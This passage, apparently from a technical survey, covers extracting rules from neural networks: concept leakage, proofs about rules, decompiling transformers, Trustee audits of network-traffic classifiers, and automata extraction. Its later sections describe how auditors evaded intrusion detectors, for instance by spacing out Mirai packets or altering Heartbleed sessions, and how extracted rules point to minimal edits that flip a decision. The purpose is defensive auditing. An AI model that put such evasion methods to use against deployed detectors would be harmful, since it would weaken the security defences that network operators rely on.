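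Measured values are smaller. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports average leakage scores of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model, 0.098 for a concept embedding model (which represents each concept by a list of numbers), and 0.108 for a probabilistic version. Each of these scores comes from a single training run. A fourth design, ECBM, scored only 0.002, but this is because it predicts the label from the image, not from its concepts. Any rule about those concepts would fail to describe how the model actually decides, despite the almost perfect leakage score.

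Other tests look for leakage by removing the legitimate information. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* shuffled the concept labels between training images and retrained each model. Each label was as common as before but had no connection with the images, so a model that still predicted the right classes must have been getting the information some other way. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage across its tests. A competing design, LF-CBM, leaked strongly because its final stage read class information from the continuous concept scores.

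*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) uses a related test. It gives a simple classifier only the concepts least related to the label and compares its performance on their true and predicted values. If the classifier does better with the predicted values, those values leak information about the label.

None of these measurements is fully reliable. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, tested their own leakage measure on synthetic data with controlled amounts of leakage. It detected the expected trends, but its stability depended on which classifier they used to estimate the information.

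The entropy-based network could leak, since f receives continuous scores whenever there is an encoder, and none of the six measures in the 2021 paper was designed to detect this. The high fidelity on the birds is some indirect evidence that f didn't depend heavily on leaked information, because rules built from rounded scores would then be unlikely to have matched it so well on the test photographs. This evidence doesn't apply to unusual inputs, where the rounded concepts and the leaked information may indicate different species.

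Developers also have a reason to tolerate leakage. Some models have side channels, which carry information from the input to the label predictor without going through the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage* notes that closing such a channel can make a model substantially worse at its task. If the channel is left open, rules written in terms of the concepts will describe only part of how the model decides.

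### Proving a rule for every input

A proof would cover the inputs that no test happens to include. To Wurm's knowledge, thirty years of work on extracting rules from neural networks had produced no earlier attempt to verify them. Wurm defines a rule as a statement of the form

φ(x) ⇒ ψ(N(x))

If the input x satisfies the condition φ, then the network's output N(x) satisfies the condition ψ. A condition may set a range for a single feature, such as age over 70, or limit a weighted sum of features, or require at least m out of n simpler conditions. Wurm then asks three questions:

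1. Does the rule hold for this network, with no exceptions?
2. Is a set of rules consistent, meaning that some network could obey all of them?
3. Is the set exhaustive, meaning that it leaves at most one possible output for every input?

The first question is co-NP-complete, both for networks of ReLU neurons, a very common type, and for networks whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. Roughly, this means that a computer can quickly check a proposed counterexample to a rule, but no known method can always quickly find one or show that none exists. The other two questions are at least as hard for the kinds of condition above.

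A ReLU neuron outputs 0 if its input is negative (off) and outputs the input unchanged if it is positive (on). For any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the network is a linear function, and standard methods can quickly determine whether any input with that pattern breaks the rule. The problem is hard because there are so many possible patterns. The digit classifier that Geng and colleagues studied has 1,024 neurons, which allows up to 2^1,024 patterns, a number with 309 digits.

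Wurm's proof shows that a rule about a network can have an exception that is very hard to find. It starts from the puzzle of setting a list of variables to true or false so that a long formula comes out true. Wurm builds a network whose output reaches 1 only when the input corresponds to a solution, so the rule "the output is always below 1" holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution. With 100 variables and one solution, the rule is correct for all but one of about 10^30 true-or-false inputs. Random testing would almost certainly miss the exception, whether it arose by accident or a developer planted it.

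These results describe the worst case. Verification software can often eliminate huge groups of patterns at once, and a rule about a small range of inputs is usually easier to check than a rule about all inputs. Even in the worst case, a small network is manageable. The 2021 paper lists 20 hidden neurons for the hospital network, which gives about a million patterns (2^20), so someone could probably check each of its rules exactly. The bird classifier is harder because a proof about photographs would have to include both f, which has only ten hidden neurons, and g, a ten-layer image network.

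Wurm also proves that if a finite, consistent set of rules of these kinds completely determines a ReLU network's output, the network must give the same output for every input. Faster computers would not remove this limit. The rules divide the inputs into a finite number of regions, and the same conditions apply throughout each region. If the output varies within a region, one can build a second network that slightly rearranges the outputs within a tiny cube and still obeys every rule. The theorem applies to numerical outputs, such as a credit score, and doesn't rule out exact rules for labels. For example, the rule x₁ ∨ (x₂ ∧ x₃), from AIhub's worked example, determines the label for all eight possible inputs.

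Without the weights, a complete check is harder still. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) explains that if a checker can only send inputs and read answers, the number of inputs it must try in the worst case is proportional to the number of possible inputs. This is impractical even for very short texts. The language model GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which are words or parts of words, so there are about 3 × 10^23 sequences of just five tokens. A customer or outside researcher therefore can't prove that a rule holds for every input to a language model unless they know something about its internal structure.

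### Transformers and language models

Modern language models are transformers, networks that read a sequence of tokens and use attention layers to combine information from different positions. The rules for birds and hospital patients assume a fixed list of concepts, so they don't transfer easily to sequences of varying length. Researchers have instead extracted programs, automata and rules about word patterns from transformers.

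In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) recovered complete programs from very small transformers. The programs are written in RASP, a family of programming languages whose operations correspond to what the parts of a transformer compute. The transformers had one, two or four layers and were trained on tasks such as sorting numbers, copying text and checking brackets.

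Their method first translates the transformer into a program that behaves identically, provided that a linear operation can replace the transformer's layer normalisation. The program is usually enormous. For a four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string, it had 16,201,616 lines. The method then deletes every part that has little effect on the output and replaces complicated operations with simple ones from a library. This left three lines, which count how often each character occurs and choose the largest count.

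Huang and colleagues counted an extraction as successful if the program matched the model on at least 90% of random test strings of up to 150 tokens. A string counted as a match only if the program and the model made the same prediction at every position that mattered in training. This is a demanding standard, but a program can still pass while differing from the model on one string in ten.

The method's success depended on how well the model had learned its task. The models were trained on short strings, and some also worked on strings up to three times as long. Models managed this on eight algorithmic tasks and 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules, such as correctly nested brackets). The method recovered a program for all eight of these tasks and nine of the languages. It failed for the models that couldn't handle longer strings.

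This is a problem for auditors because models that have learned unreliable shortcuts most need inspection. An auditor could treat the method's failure as a warning, and Huang and colleagues regard it as informative. But the method also failed on five models that did handle longer strings, so some warnings would be false alarms. In one bracket task, the method failed at the step that replaces layer normalisation.

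Others have looked for finite automata. *Moving Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes work from 2024 that treated transformers as black boxes, approximated how they move between states, and converted the result into an automaton. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) reports automata inside versions of GPT-2 with 124 million to 744 million parameters. These models are much larger than Huang and colleagues', but the tasks were still narrow, requiring the model to track a state as a sequence of inputs changed it.

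Agarwal and colleagues propose a general method for converting a one-layer transformer into a weighted automaton, in which each transition carries a number. The method requires a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending, up to a chosen length. With an alphabet of two letters and a maximum length of ten, the table has about 4 million entries. With GPT-2's vocabulary and a maximum length of two, it has about 6 × 10^18. They have not run the method on a real transformer and give the table's size as the reason.

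*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to extracting rules from a real language model. It examines GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. The rules describe features, which are recurring patterns in the model's internal activity. The team found these features using sparse autoencoders, additional networks that re-express this activity as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary.

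An attention head, one of the units in an attention layer, looks back from the current token to earlier ones. Most of the rules therefore consist of an earlier feature, a current feature and a result. One of the paper's illustrations is

[Canadian city] … speaks → English

Friedman and colleagues call this a skip-gram rule. An absence rule has the opposite effect. For example, "Montreal" before "speaks" makes "English" less likely. A counting rule depends on how often something occurs. One feature, for instance, responded more strongly when "games" appeared several times.

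The team calculated from the model's weights how much attention each pair of features attracts and how strongly the earlier feature promotes the result. The dictionary allows about 600 million pairs, so they shortlisted 10,000 for each result and ranked those. Around 100 skip-gram rules joined with OR could describe more than half of the features they examined well. The fit was generally worse in the higher layers, which build on the results of the lower ones.

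The test was fairly easy to pass because it used the texts that activated a feature most strongly and random texts that didn't activate it at all. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that an overly broad rule can still pass, since random texts seldom resemble the strong examples.

An auditor who looked only at texts that activate a feature would be unlikely to discover what suppresses it. For example, one feature responds to "com" after "://", at the end of a web address, but the word "twitter" suppresses it. More than a quarter of the features in the first layer had an absence rule, meaning a rule that describes this kind of suppression. Among texts that matched a skip-gram pattern, between 5% and 25% also contained something that suppresses the response.

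Friedman and colleagues also confirmed the effect by experiment. They added one to four copies of a suppressing word to the front of texts that activated a first-layer feature, and the feature's response weakened as they added more copies. An attacker would like to find words that switch off a safeguard in a similar way, but these words weakened only a single internal feature, and the team didn't test whether the model's output changed. Neither they nor Huang and colleagues report finding a vulnerability with their rules or programs.

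## Have extracted rules exposed faults in trained models?

Extracted rules have exposed several real faults, and the best-documented ones are in classifiers of network traffic. These classifiers pick out attacks, malware or particular applications from the data passing through a network. They suit this kind of audit because their inputs, such as a packet's length, port number and protocol, are often close to concepts already, so many of them need no concept encoder.

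Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) report the fullest test in *AI/ML for Network Security*. They wrote Trustee, a program that extracts a decision tree from any classifier, and applied it to published models with public code and data. They used each tree to identify a possible fault in the model. In the four cases described here, they then tested the model itself on altered or newly collected traffic, a step that most work on rule extraction omits.

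### How Trustee builds a tree

Trustee needs a model's answers and a set of inputs, preferably the data that trained the model. It works as follows:

1. Run all the inputs through the model and record its answers as their labels.
2. Draw a random sample of the inputs (30% is the suggested starting point), train a decision tree on part of the sample and test it on the rest.
3. Find the test inputs on which the tree and the model disagree, and add extra copies of them to the pool with the model's answers, so that later trees are more likely to get them right.
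4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 50 times and keep the tree with the highest fidelity.
5. Prune this tree to the k branches that handle the most inputs. The suggested starting value of k is 10.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 about ten times, and output the tree that agrees most often with the others.

With these settings, Trustee trains 500 trees to produce one. For classifiers, it measures fidelity as an F1 score that treats the model's predictions as correct, so a score of 1 means the tree and the model agree completely.

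The last step protects against an unlucky sample. Jacobs and colleagues ran the procedure 50 times without this step on one intrusion detector. Most of the trees agreed closely, but a few matched the others on only about 80% of inputs, and an auditor who ran the procedure once might have received one of those few.

The tree for that detector had 899 nodes before pruning made it readable. Jacobs and colleagues argue that branches covering few inputs mostly reflect quirks of the training data, and that an auditor can ignore them when explaining a model's main decisions. Ignoring these branches makes much more sense in a search for shortcuts than in a search for rare faults, because a feature that classifies most of the data will appear near the top of the tree.

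With Trustee, an expert makes the diagnosis, using the tree, the number of inputs on each branch and the range of values each feature takes. If two or three features are enough to classify nearly all the inputs, the model may have learned a shortcut, or the task may just be easy. The expert can also remove the most important feature and retrain the model. If its accuracy hardly changes, the data probably contains many interchangeable clues to the label, some of them accidental. Comparing the feature values with those in real traffic can help the expert judge whether the model is likely to fail on out-of-distribution inputs.

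### The VPN classifier

A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's traffic through an encrypted tunnel. One of the published models was a neural network built to distinguish VPN traffic from other traffic. Its input was the first 784 bytes of each sample, with each byte treated as a separate feature. Its designers reported precision and recall of at least 99.9%.

Trustee extracted a tree with only three splits, each on a single byte. The tree reproduced all of the network's decisions on the test cases, for an F1 score of 1.00. The first split tested whether byte 49 was 17 or less, in which case the sample was probably VPN traffic.

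Jacobs and colleagues had to look at the raw data to find out what byte 49 was. Every sample of ordinary traffic included an Ethernet header, which contains the hardware addresses of the sending and receiving machines. About 90% of the VPN samples had no such header, so the data that normally follows it started earlier. Byte 49 in those samples was a code for the transport protocol, which is 6 for TCP and 17 for UDP, while in the ordinary samples it was part of the sending machine's hardware address. The tree was separating protocol codes from essentially random pieces of addresses, and neither has anything to do with whether traffic goes through a VPN.

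The tree needed its other two splits partly because two of the machines that generated ordinary traffic happened to fall on the VPN side of the first split. Their addresses had the values 13 and 2 in that position.

This was a serious fault in a model with almost perfect test scores, and three short rules were enough to point to it. Jacobs and colleagues then checked whether the network really depended on the three bytes. They changed them in the VPN samples to imitate ordinary traffic, so that the tree would misclassify every one. They also tried altering larger ranges of bytes. The table gives the network's own scores, averaged over the two classes:

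| Bytes altered | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.956 | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.956 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.861 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.757 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.555 | 0.398 |

Altering the three bytes had no measurable effect. Because the headers were misaligned, many other bytes also revealed the label, and the network could use those instead. Altering the first 128 bytes, about a sixth of the input, reduced the network's accuracy to near chance.

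The tree matched the network on every test case but was wrong about what would happen if someone changed the bytes. The clues in the headers almost always occurred together in the original data, so a tree that used three of them gave the same answers as a network that used dozens. The test set contained no samples in which the clues conflicted, so measuring fidelity could not reveal the difference. The rules still helped the auditor, because any of the redundant clues would have led to the missing headers, but an attacker who relied on them would have changed three bytes to no effect.

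### Heartbleed, port scans and Mirai

The next case was a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. It was supposed to recognise 13 kinds of attack in CIC-IDS-2017, a widely used public dataset of artificially generated network traffic. One was Heartbleed, in which the attacker sends a server a short message but overstates its length, and a vulnerable server pads its reply with private data from its memory.

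The test portion of the dataset had as few as three Heartbleed samples, against about 680,000 of another attack. Jacobs and colleagues balanced the training data, retrained the forest and extracted a tree from it. The tree's first split picked out all the Heartbleed samples by the size of the largest packet the server sent back. When they removed that feature, the total time between the server's packets worked almost as well. They found from the recorded traffic that the attacker had never closed the connection between messages, which produced unusually high values for both features.

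They therefore generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks with the same tool, but closed the connection once the server had leaked its data. The forest detected none of them. The packets were about as large as before, so the first split of the pruned tree should have labelled all the attacks as Heartbleed. As with the VPN classifier, the tree helped find the fault but did not predict how the model would behave. They needed the second feature and a look at the recordings to design this test.

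The third model, nPrintML, represents each packet as a list of bits, for a total of 4,480 features. It had an F1 score of 0.999 on CIC-IDS-2017. The tree relied on bits of the "time to live" (TTL) field, a counter that starts at a value set by the sender's operating system and falls by one at each router. The attacks in the dataset came from machines outside the network and the harmless traffic from machines inside, so the counter indicated where a packet had come from. Most attacks came from a Linux machine with a starting value of 64, while one type came from a Windows machine with a starting value of 128.

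Jacobs and colleagues removed the TTL bits and other prominent features, retraining the model as they went. When only the bits of one optional header field were left, the F1 score was still 0.990. They then tried the original model on traffic from their own campus, using the alerts of Suricata, a conventional rule-based intrusion detector, as labels. The average F1 score was 0.282, and the model recognised none of the 1,344 denial-of-service flows. (A flow is the series of packets exchanged in one connection.)

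The campus result alone doesn't prove that the TTL field was the cause, since the campus differs from the test network in many ways and Suricata's labels contain errors. There is more specific evidence for a smaller fault. In a port scan, an attacker checks which services a machine offers. According to the tree, the model recognised these scans by the absence of a second packet. But most of the scans on the campus network contained a second packet, which attackers send to avoid triggering a common defence, and the model missed most of them.

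Kitsune, the fourth model, is a set of neural networks that learn what normal traffic looks like and give each packet an anomaly score. Jacobs and colleagues examined how it detects Mirai, malicious software that takes over devices such as cameras. A pruned tree reproduced its scores well using little more than the number of packets sent per period. In the recorded attack, infected devices sent about six times as many packets per second as during normal operation, which is unlikely in a real network. When the team spaced out the attack packets without changing their order, the anomaly scores fell into the range for harmless traffic. They add that Kitsune may still detect other attacks if it is trained on realistic data.

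Only part of the credit for the Kitsune result belongs to the extracted rules. An earlier critique had shown that a simple statistical method detected this attack about as well as Kitsune did, and Jacobs and colleagues chose the case for that reason.

They also warn that a model isn't necessarily trustworthy just because its extracted tree reveals no shortcuts, though one confirmed shortcut proves it unreliable. They say their cases are in no way representative of the field, because few published models come with the code and data needed to reproduce them.

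They also did not compare experts who had the tree with experts who had only the data or another explanation, which would have directly tested whether rules help an auditor. The people who found the faults had also designed the program, and they knew network protocols well enough to identify a field from its position in a packet.

### Repairing the training data

If a tree has led to the right diagnosis, correcting the fault should improve the model. *In Search of netUnicorn* (Beltiukov, Gupta and colleagues, 2023), by members of the same research group, tested this using netUnicorn, a platform for collecting network data. The team trained a model, extracted a tree with Trustee, looked for shortcuts, changed how they collected the data, and repeated the cycle.

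The task was to detect attackers who were guessing passwords on a web server. The team trained four kinds of model on traffic from a university campus and tested them on traffic between several commercial cloud services, which the models had never encountered. The ranges in the table cover all four models:

| Round | Top split in the tree | F1 on campus | F1 on unseen clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | TTL of 63 or less | 1.00 | 0.56–0.66 |
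| 1 | Server's initial window size | 0.97–1.00 | 0.61–0.78 |
| 2 | Average size of data segments sent | 0.88–0.97 | 0.92–0.95 |

In the first round, almost all the harmless campus machines had the same TTL value, so the models treated any other value as a sign of an attack. The team added a wider mix of machines, but this helped only a little. The next tree relied on the window size, the amount of data the server will initially accept. Beltiukov and colleagues judged that window size should be only weakly related to password guessing. They made the attack tool open a new connection for each guess and added a larger and more varied set of harmless traffic. After that, they found no obvious shortcut in the tree, and the models did far better on the unseen clouds.

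The study's comparisons strengthen the evidence from the before-and-after scores. Repeatedly doubling the data without changing the collection method raised the F1 score to between 0.67 and 0.82 at best. Deleting the suspicious feature gave scores ranging from 0.58 to 0.91 in the second round. This fits the VPN case, where a model that lost one clue could use another. Knowing the cause of a shortcut was therefore more useful than knowing which feature to delete.

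But the team could have noticed the shortcut without a tree. They also applied LIME and SHAP, which score how much each feature contributed to a single decision, to 100 randomly chosen inputs, and both methods ranked TTL first every time. Beltiukov and colleagues say these scores were not enough to establish that the models had learned a shortcut, because each score explains one decision, while the tree describes the whole model. But an expert who saw the same feature ranked first in 100 explanations would probably have investigated it.

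The final tree also did not reveal a weakness that the team found by trying a different password-guessing program. The average F1 score on the new attacks was only about 0.85, and it rose to 0.93 when examples from the second program were added to the training data. The team say they can't guarantee that no other bias remains.

### Audits that followed

In January 2025, the Trustee team and colleagues (Willinger, Ferreira et al.) published an editorial, *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!*, reporting that they had examined nine models with F1 scores close to 1, taken from eight reproducible papers, and found none of them credible. In every case they traced the problem to how the training data was collected, generated, represented or used. They describe their selection of papers as informal and ad hoc. Seven of the nine models are the cases from the 2022 study, and the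 two new ones are recent classifiers of encrypted traffic.

An independent audit was less successful. Kumar and Thing (2024), in *Evaluating The Explainability of … Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, applied Trustee to Kitsune and three newer detectors. Because these models produce scores instead of labels, the measure of fidelity was R²:

R² = 1 − Σ (M(x) − R(x))² ÷ Σ (M(x) − M̄)²

M(x) is the detector's score for input x, R(x) is the tree's, and M̄ is the detector's average score. An R² of 1 means the tree reproduces every detector score exactly. An R² of 0 means it does no better than always predicting the average, and a negative value means it does worse.

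For Kitsune and the Mirai attack, Jacobs and colleagues reported an R² of 0.99 before pruning and 0.94 with three branches. Kumar and Thing obtained 0.786 and 0.697, and their unpruned tree had 133,377 nodes. The difference may come from the data, as Jacobs and colleagues used a subset with equal numbers of harmless and malicious packets. For a detector called HorusEye, the unpruned tree had an R² of −1.365, and pruning reduced it to a single node, which gives the same answer for every input and is therefore unsuitable for auditing the model.

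ENIDrift, another of the detectors, converts each packet into a list of 200 numbers with no individual meaning, so an expert can't interpret the tree's most prominent features, numbers 44 and 9. SHAP gave the most weight to numbers 115, 89 and 47. Kumar and Thing found that the two methods conflicted for most of the detectors, and an auditor would have no easy way to tell which was right.

The researchers found a weakness in HorusEye without using its tree. When they repeated the earlier test with spaced-out Mirai packets, HorusEye's anomaly scores also fell, though less than Kitsune's. The tree suggested that HorusEye relied mainly on packet sizes, so an auditor guided by the tree might never have tried changing the packet rate.

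Trustee performed just as badly in *IDSForge* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), where its trees agreed with a neural anomaly detector on only 47% to 60% of the test flows across three datasets. A newer method, SCD-Tree, reached 93% to 95%. The methods could learn only from harmless traffic and the detector's answers to it, which severely handicaps Trustee because it works by imitating both "harmless" and "attack" decisions. The low scores are therefore weak evidence of how Trustee performs with ordinary training data, but they matter to an auditor who has no examples of attacks.

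### Finding the same faults without rules

The faults in these cases came from the data, and some researchers look for such faults by examining the data directly. In *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, Roy and Minu (2026) examined a dataset of 3.6 million flows from a network of internet-connected devices. In six of the seven attack categories, 99.5% of the malicious flows came from one machine. The dataset's creators also recorded each kind of attack in a separate period, so the date alone was a strong clue for identifying an attack.

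Roy and Minu compared models trained on different groups of features. A model built from boosted decision trees had an average F1 score of 92.58% with only features that describe traffic behavior, and 99.28% with timestamps added. The training and test data came from separate recordings, but the model could still use timestamps as a shortcut because recordings of the same kind of attack came from the same period.

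Removing the machines' addresses, however, lowered the score only slightly, from 88.36% to 88.07%, even though inspecting the data had shown that they were an obvious shortcut. An auditor who inspects just the data can learn which clues are available, but not which of them a particular model uses.

*Bias in the Shadows* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) automates part of the inspection. The study criticises Trustee for depending on the particular classifier, and proposes a program called BiasSeeker that needs no classifier at all. It ranks every field in the packets by how strongly it is associated with the label, using adjusted mutual information:

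AMI = (I − E[I]) ÷ (max(H(X), H(Y)) − E[I])

As in the leakage score, I measures how much the field X reveals about the label Y, and H measures uncertainty. E[I] is the value of I expected by chance. The result is about 0 for an unrelated field and 1 for a field whose values match the labels one to one. An expert then reviews the top of the list and decides which associations are accidental.

Wang and colleagues applied this method to 19 public datasets of encrypted traffic. Network addresses and port numbers consistently ranked near the top. In a further test on six datasets, replacing these fields with zeros reduced the accuracy of both a neural network and a decision tree on every dataset. Hiding other suspicious fields had less consistent effects and sometimes improved accuracy.

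BiasSeeker reduces hundreds of fields to a short list without any concern about fidelity. Wang and colleagues argue that any field a model exploits as a shortcut must be associated with the label, but this is not true when a shortcut depends on a combination of fields. In an exclusive-or problem, a ranking of single fields could place both inputs at the bottom, while an extracted rule would contain the combination. Rules can therefore reveal some shortcuts that such a statistical search would miss, though none of the published cases was of this type.

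### Counterexamples from an algorithm

With Trustee, an expert has to examine the tree, suspect a fault and devise a test for it. For some networks, an algorithm can find inputs that expose faults without an expert's help. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, did this with recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update an internal state after each symbol. Their networks accepted or rejected strings of characters.

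Their method extracts a finite automaton, which also reads one symbol at a time but has only a limited number of states. The method uses L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns an automaton by sending a "teacher" two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether a given string is accepted. An equivalence query tests whether a complete proposed automaton is correct. If it isn't, the teacher has to supply a counterexample, a string on which the automaton gives the wrong answer.

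With a neural network as the teacher, a membership query is easy, since one just runs the string through the network. An equivalence query is hard because there are infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues answer it approximately:

1. Divide the network's internal states into a few groups, which gives a second, rough automaton.
2. Explore this rough automaton alongside the one that L* has proposed, and look for a string on which they conflict.
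3. Run that string through the network. If the L* automaton was wrong, return the string to L* as a counterexample.
4. Otherwise the rough automaton was wrong, because one of its groups contained states that behave differently. Split that group and start the comparison again.

Every counterexample is therefore a real disagreement between the proposed automaton and the network. But if the two automata end up equivalent, that doesn't prove that either matches the network. The method needs access to the network's internal states, so a developer or an auditor with the weights can use it, but an outsider who can only send queries can't.

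One network was trained to recognise strings with correctly nested parentheses. The first automata that L* extracted from it were correct only for shallow nesting, and each counterexample let them handle one more level. For one version of the network, the final automaton handled eight levels and agreed with the network on 99.98% of the training strings. Searching for counterexamples by random sampling for the same amount of time produced an automaton that handled only two levels and agreed with the network on 87.12% of the strings.

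In the next-to-last counterexample, the network was wrong instead of the automaton. The network accepted a string with unbalanced parentheses, although it had made no mistakes on a training set of about 44,600 strings.

A network trained to recognise simple email addresses had 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but Weiss and colleagues' extraction method found that it accepted "25.net", "2hs.net" and "5x.nem", none of which has an @ sign. These were three of the seven counterexamples they list, and each took less than four seconds to find. In the other four, the network was right and the automaton was wrong. Random sampling found none of these errors in 400 seconds.

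The automaton described the email network poorly. After about three minutes it had 134 states, its accuracy on the training strings was almost random, and the next step ran out of time. Weiss and colleagues found that when a network hasn't learned its task properly, the method typically produces several misclassified strings quickly, builds a large automaton and then times out. So the search for rules exposed the fault even though it produced no usable rules, which means that finding a fault didn't require high fidelity. High fidelity wasn't enough either, because the VPN tree had perfect fidelity on its test set and still misrepresented what the network depended on.

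L* has an advantage over Trustee because it searches for strings on which the rules and the network disagree. Trustee also learns from disagreements, but only from those in the data it receives. An auditor using L* can find an input such as "25.net" that no one had thought to include in the test set.

A counterexample, however, shows only that the automaton and the network disagree. To tell which is wrong, the auditor needs an exact definition of the correct answer. Such a definition exists for email addresses and parentheses, but not for photographs of wolves. The networks tested were also small, with alphabets of at most 38 symbols. Even so, Weiss and colleagues say they could find many simple misclassified inputs for many networks with perfect scores on large test sets.

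### Using the rules instead of the network

A decision tree is easier to verify than a neural network, because each branch is a short list of threshold tests and a computer can often check the branches one at a time. Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama built on this idea in 2018 when they introduced VIPER for reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a reward, for example in a game. VIPER extracts a decision tree that imitates the trained network, which is called a policy.

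Jacobs and colleagues borrowed part of Trustee's correction step from this line of work, but they point out that Trustee selects trees by fidelity, while VIPER selects them by the reward they earn. Metis, a later program for policies that manage computer networks, also selects trees by reward. A tree that avoids one of the policy's mistakes may earn a higher reward, which makes it a better replacement for the policy but a worse tool for finding the policy's faults.

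Verification has a similar limitation. A proof that the tree never takes a dangerous action applies to the network only if the two agree on every relevant input. If the check fails, it can produce a situation in which the tree behaves dangerously, and an auditor can then try that situation on the network. For a guarantee, the developer has to deploy the tree instead of the network. The large trees that VIPER tends to produce may be suitable for this, because a computer can check a tree that is too large for people to read easily.

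Fu and colleagues designed IDSForge, an intrusion detector, on the same principle. During training, a neural network learns from harmless traffic alone. For each harmless flow it produces a box, which is a set of allowed ranges such as

120 ≤ average packet length ≤ 860

The program merges these boxes into a smaller set of rules for each server without changing what they accept. If H₁, H₂ and so on are the boxes for a server, the detector raises an alarm for a flow x when

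x ∉ H₁ ∪ H₂ ∪ …

These decisions don't use the neural network. Suricata can apply the rules directly, and an operator who wants to understand an alarm can see which ranges the flow violated.

The fidelity of these rules is 100% by definition, because there is no separate model whose outputs could differ from theirs. IDSForge had F1 scores between 98.79% and 99.89% on six public datasets. Operators can also change or delete a rule without retraining.

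This avoids the VPN tree's own problem, but a rule that describes a detector exactly can still be a shortcut, which is the problem the tree exposed. Jacobs and colleagues had found unrealistic attacks in two of the six datasets, CIC-IDS-2017 and the Kitsune data. Training only on harmless traffic doesn't solve this, because any artifact that makes the recorded attacks look unusual will also make them easier to detect. Someone would have to search the rules for such cases, and there are 15,850 rules for CIC-IDS-2017 alone. Fu and colleagues leave for future work what happens when attackers probe the rules or imitate the traffic the rules allow.

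## Can an attacker use the rules to change a decision?

Rules that described a network exactly would also show how to change its decisions. *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) proved this for rules that hold for every input, and *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) proved a version for one input at a time. Most extracted rules are only approximate, so these proofs don't apply to them. People have still used partial descriptions of a network to design input edits that fooled it, but these edits were only modestly better than random ones in the cases where researchers compared them.

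### Reasons and changes

The 2020 paper defines two kinds of explanation for a model's decision on a particular input. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose current values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take. A contrastive explanation is a set of features that can change the decision if they take new values while everything else stays the same. Both kinds of set must be minimal, meaning that a set no longer meets its definition if any feature is removed.

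A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each set. The theorem is that the changes are the minimal hitting sets of the reasons, and vice versa.

Take the rule

f = (a ∧ b) ∨ c

and an input with a = b = c = 1, so that f is 1. There are two reasons for this answer. One is {a, b}, because f is 1 whenever a and b are both 1, and the other is {c}. Setting c to 0 doesn't change the answer, because a and b still guarantee it. Setting a and b to 0 doesn't change it either, because c does. The attacker has to break both reasons, which takes c and one of the other two. The minimal changes are therefore {a, c} and {b, c}.

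The method also works in reverse. Someone who knew only the changes {a, c} and {b, c} could find the minimal sets that contain at least one member of each, which are {c} and {a, b}.

The proof starts from the fact that if a change leaves some reason untouched, the values in that reason still guarantee the old answer. So any change that alters the answer must include a feature from every reason. Conversely, if a set of features includes one from every reason, the features outside it can't contain a complete reason. They therefore can't guarantee the answer, so some new values for the features in the set must change it. Ignatiev and colleagues derive the theorem from Raymond Reiter's 1980s work on diagnosing faulty systems.

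A decision is harder to change when several reasons are each sufficient for it. The number of conditions in a rule is therefore a poor guide to how hard a decision is to change. Suppose a patient is predicted to recover because of "no liver disease, no stroke and no malignancy". This is one reason with three features, and changing any one of them overturns the prediction. If each feature were a sufficient reason by itself, the attacker would have to change all three.

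If the input is a = b = c = 0, f is 0 and the two lists swap, so the reasons for the answer are {a, c} and {b, c}, and the changes are {c} and {a, b}. An attacker therefore only has to complete one of a class's reasons to get an input into the class, but has to break all of them to get an input out. At the sheepfold, setting off a false alarm should be easier than getting a wolf past the camera whenever the network has several ways of recognising a wolf.

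The survey *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) adds the corollary that a feature belongs to some reason if and only if it belongs to some change. An attacker with a complete list of reasons can therefore ignore every feature that appears in none of them.

The theorem doesn't account for how difficult an edit is, or whether it is possible at all. For example, a malware author could escape the rule has_write_execute_section ∧ ¬has_debug by changing either feature, but the program may need the section to run. The theorem also covers only a change to any other label, so an attacker who wants one particular wrong label out of many needs a separate calculation.

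Ignatiev and colleagues listed every reason and every change for inputs from six datasets, including data on income, lending and criminal reoffending. The models were boosted decision trees, not neural networks. The changes contained between 1.4 and 3.6 features on average, depending on the dataset, and many contained only one. The reasons were usually longer. Editing a few features was therefore often enough to change the decision, and the averages include larger changes that an attacker would not need.

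In another experiment, they used a single calculation to find both a shortcut that a model had learned and a way to exploit it. They trained boosted trees to distinguish real handwritten digits from fakes produced by a neural network, and the trees were right on 80% of the test images. For one real 6, changing a single pixel near the edge changed the answer. The network that made the fakes sometimes left gray pixels at the edges, which real digits seldom have, and the trees had learned to classify images using these pixels.

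### From a rule to an adversarial example

In the 2019 paper, the definitions no longer depend on a particular input. An explanation is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees a given decision for every input that has them, and a counterexample is a minimal set that guarantees a different decision. Ignatiev and colleagues prove that every explanation conflicts with every counterexample, meaning that they assign different values to at least one feature. Otherwise, one input could match both, and the model would have to produce two different decisions for it.

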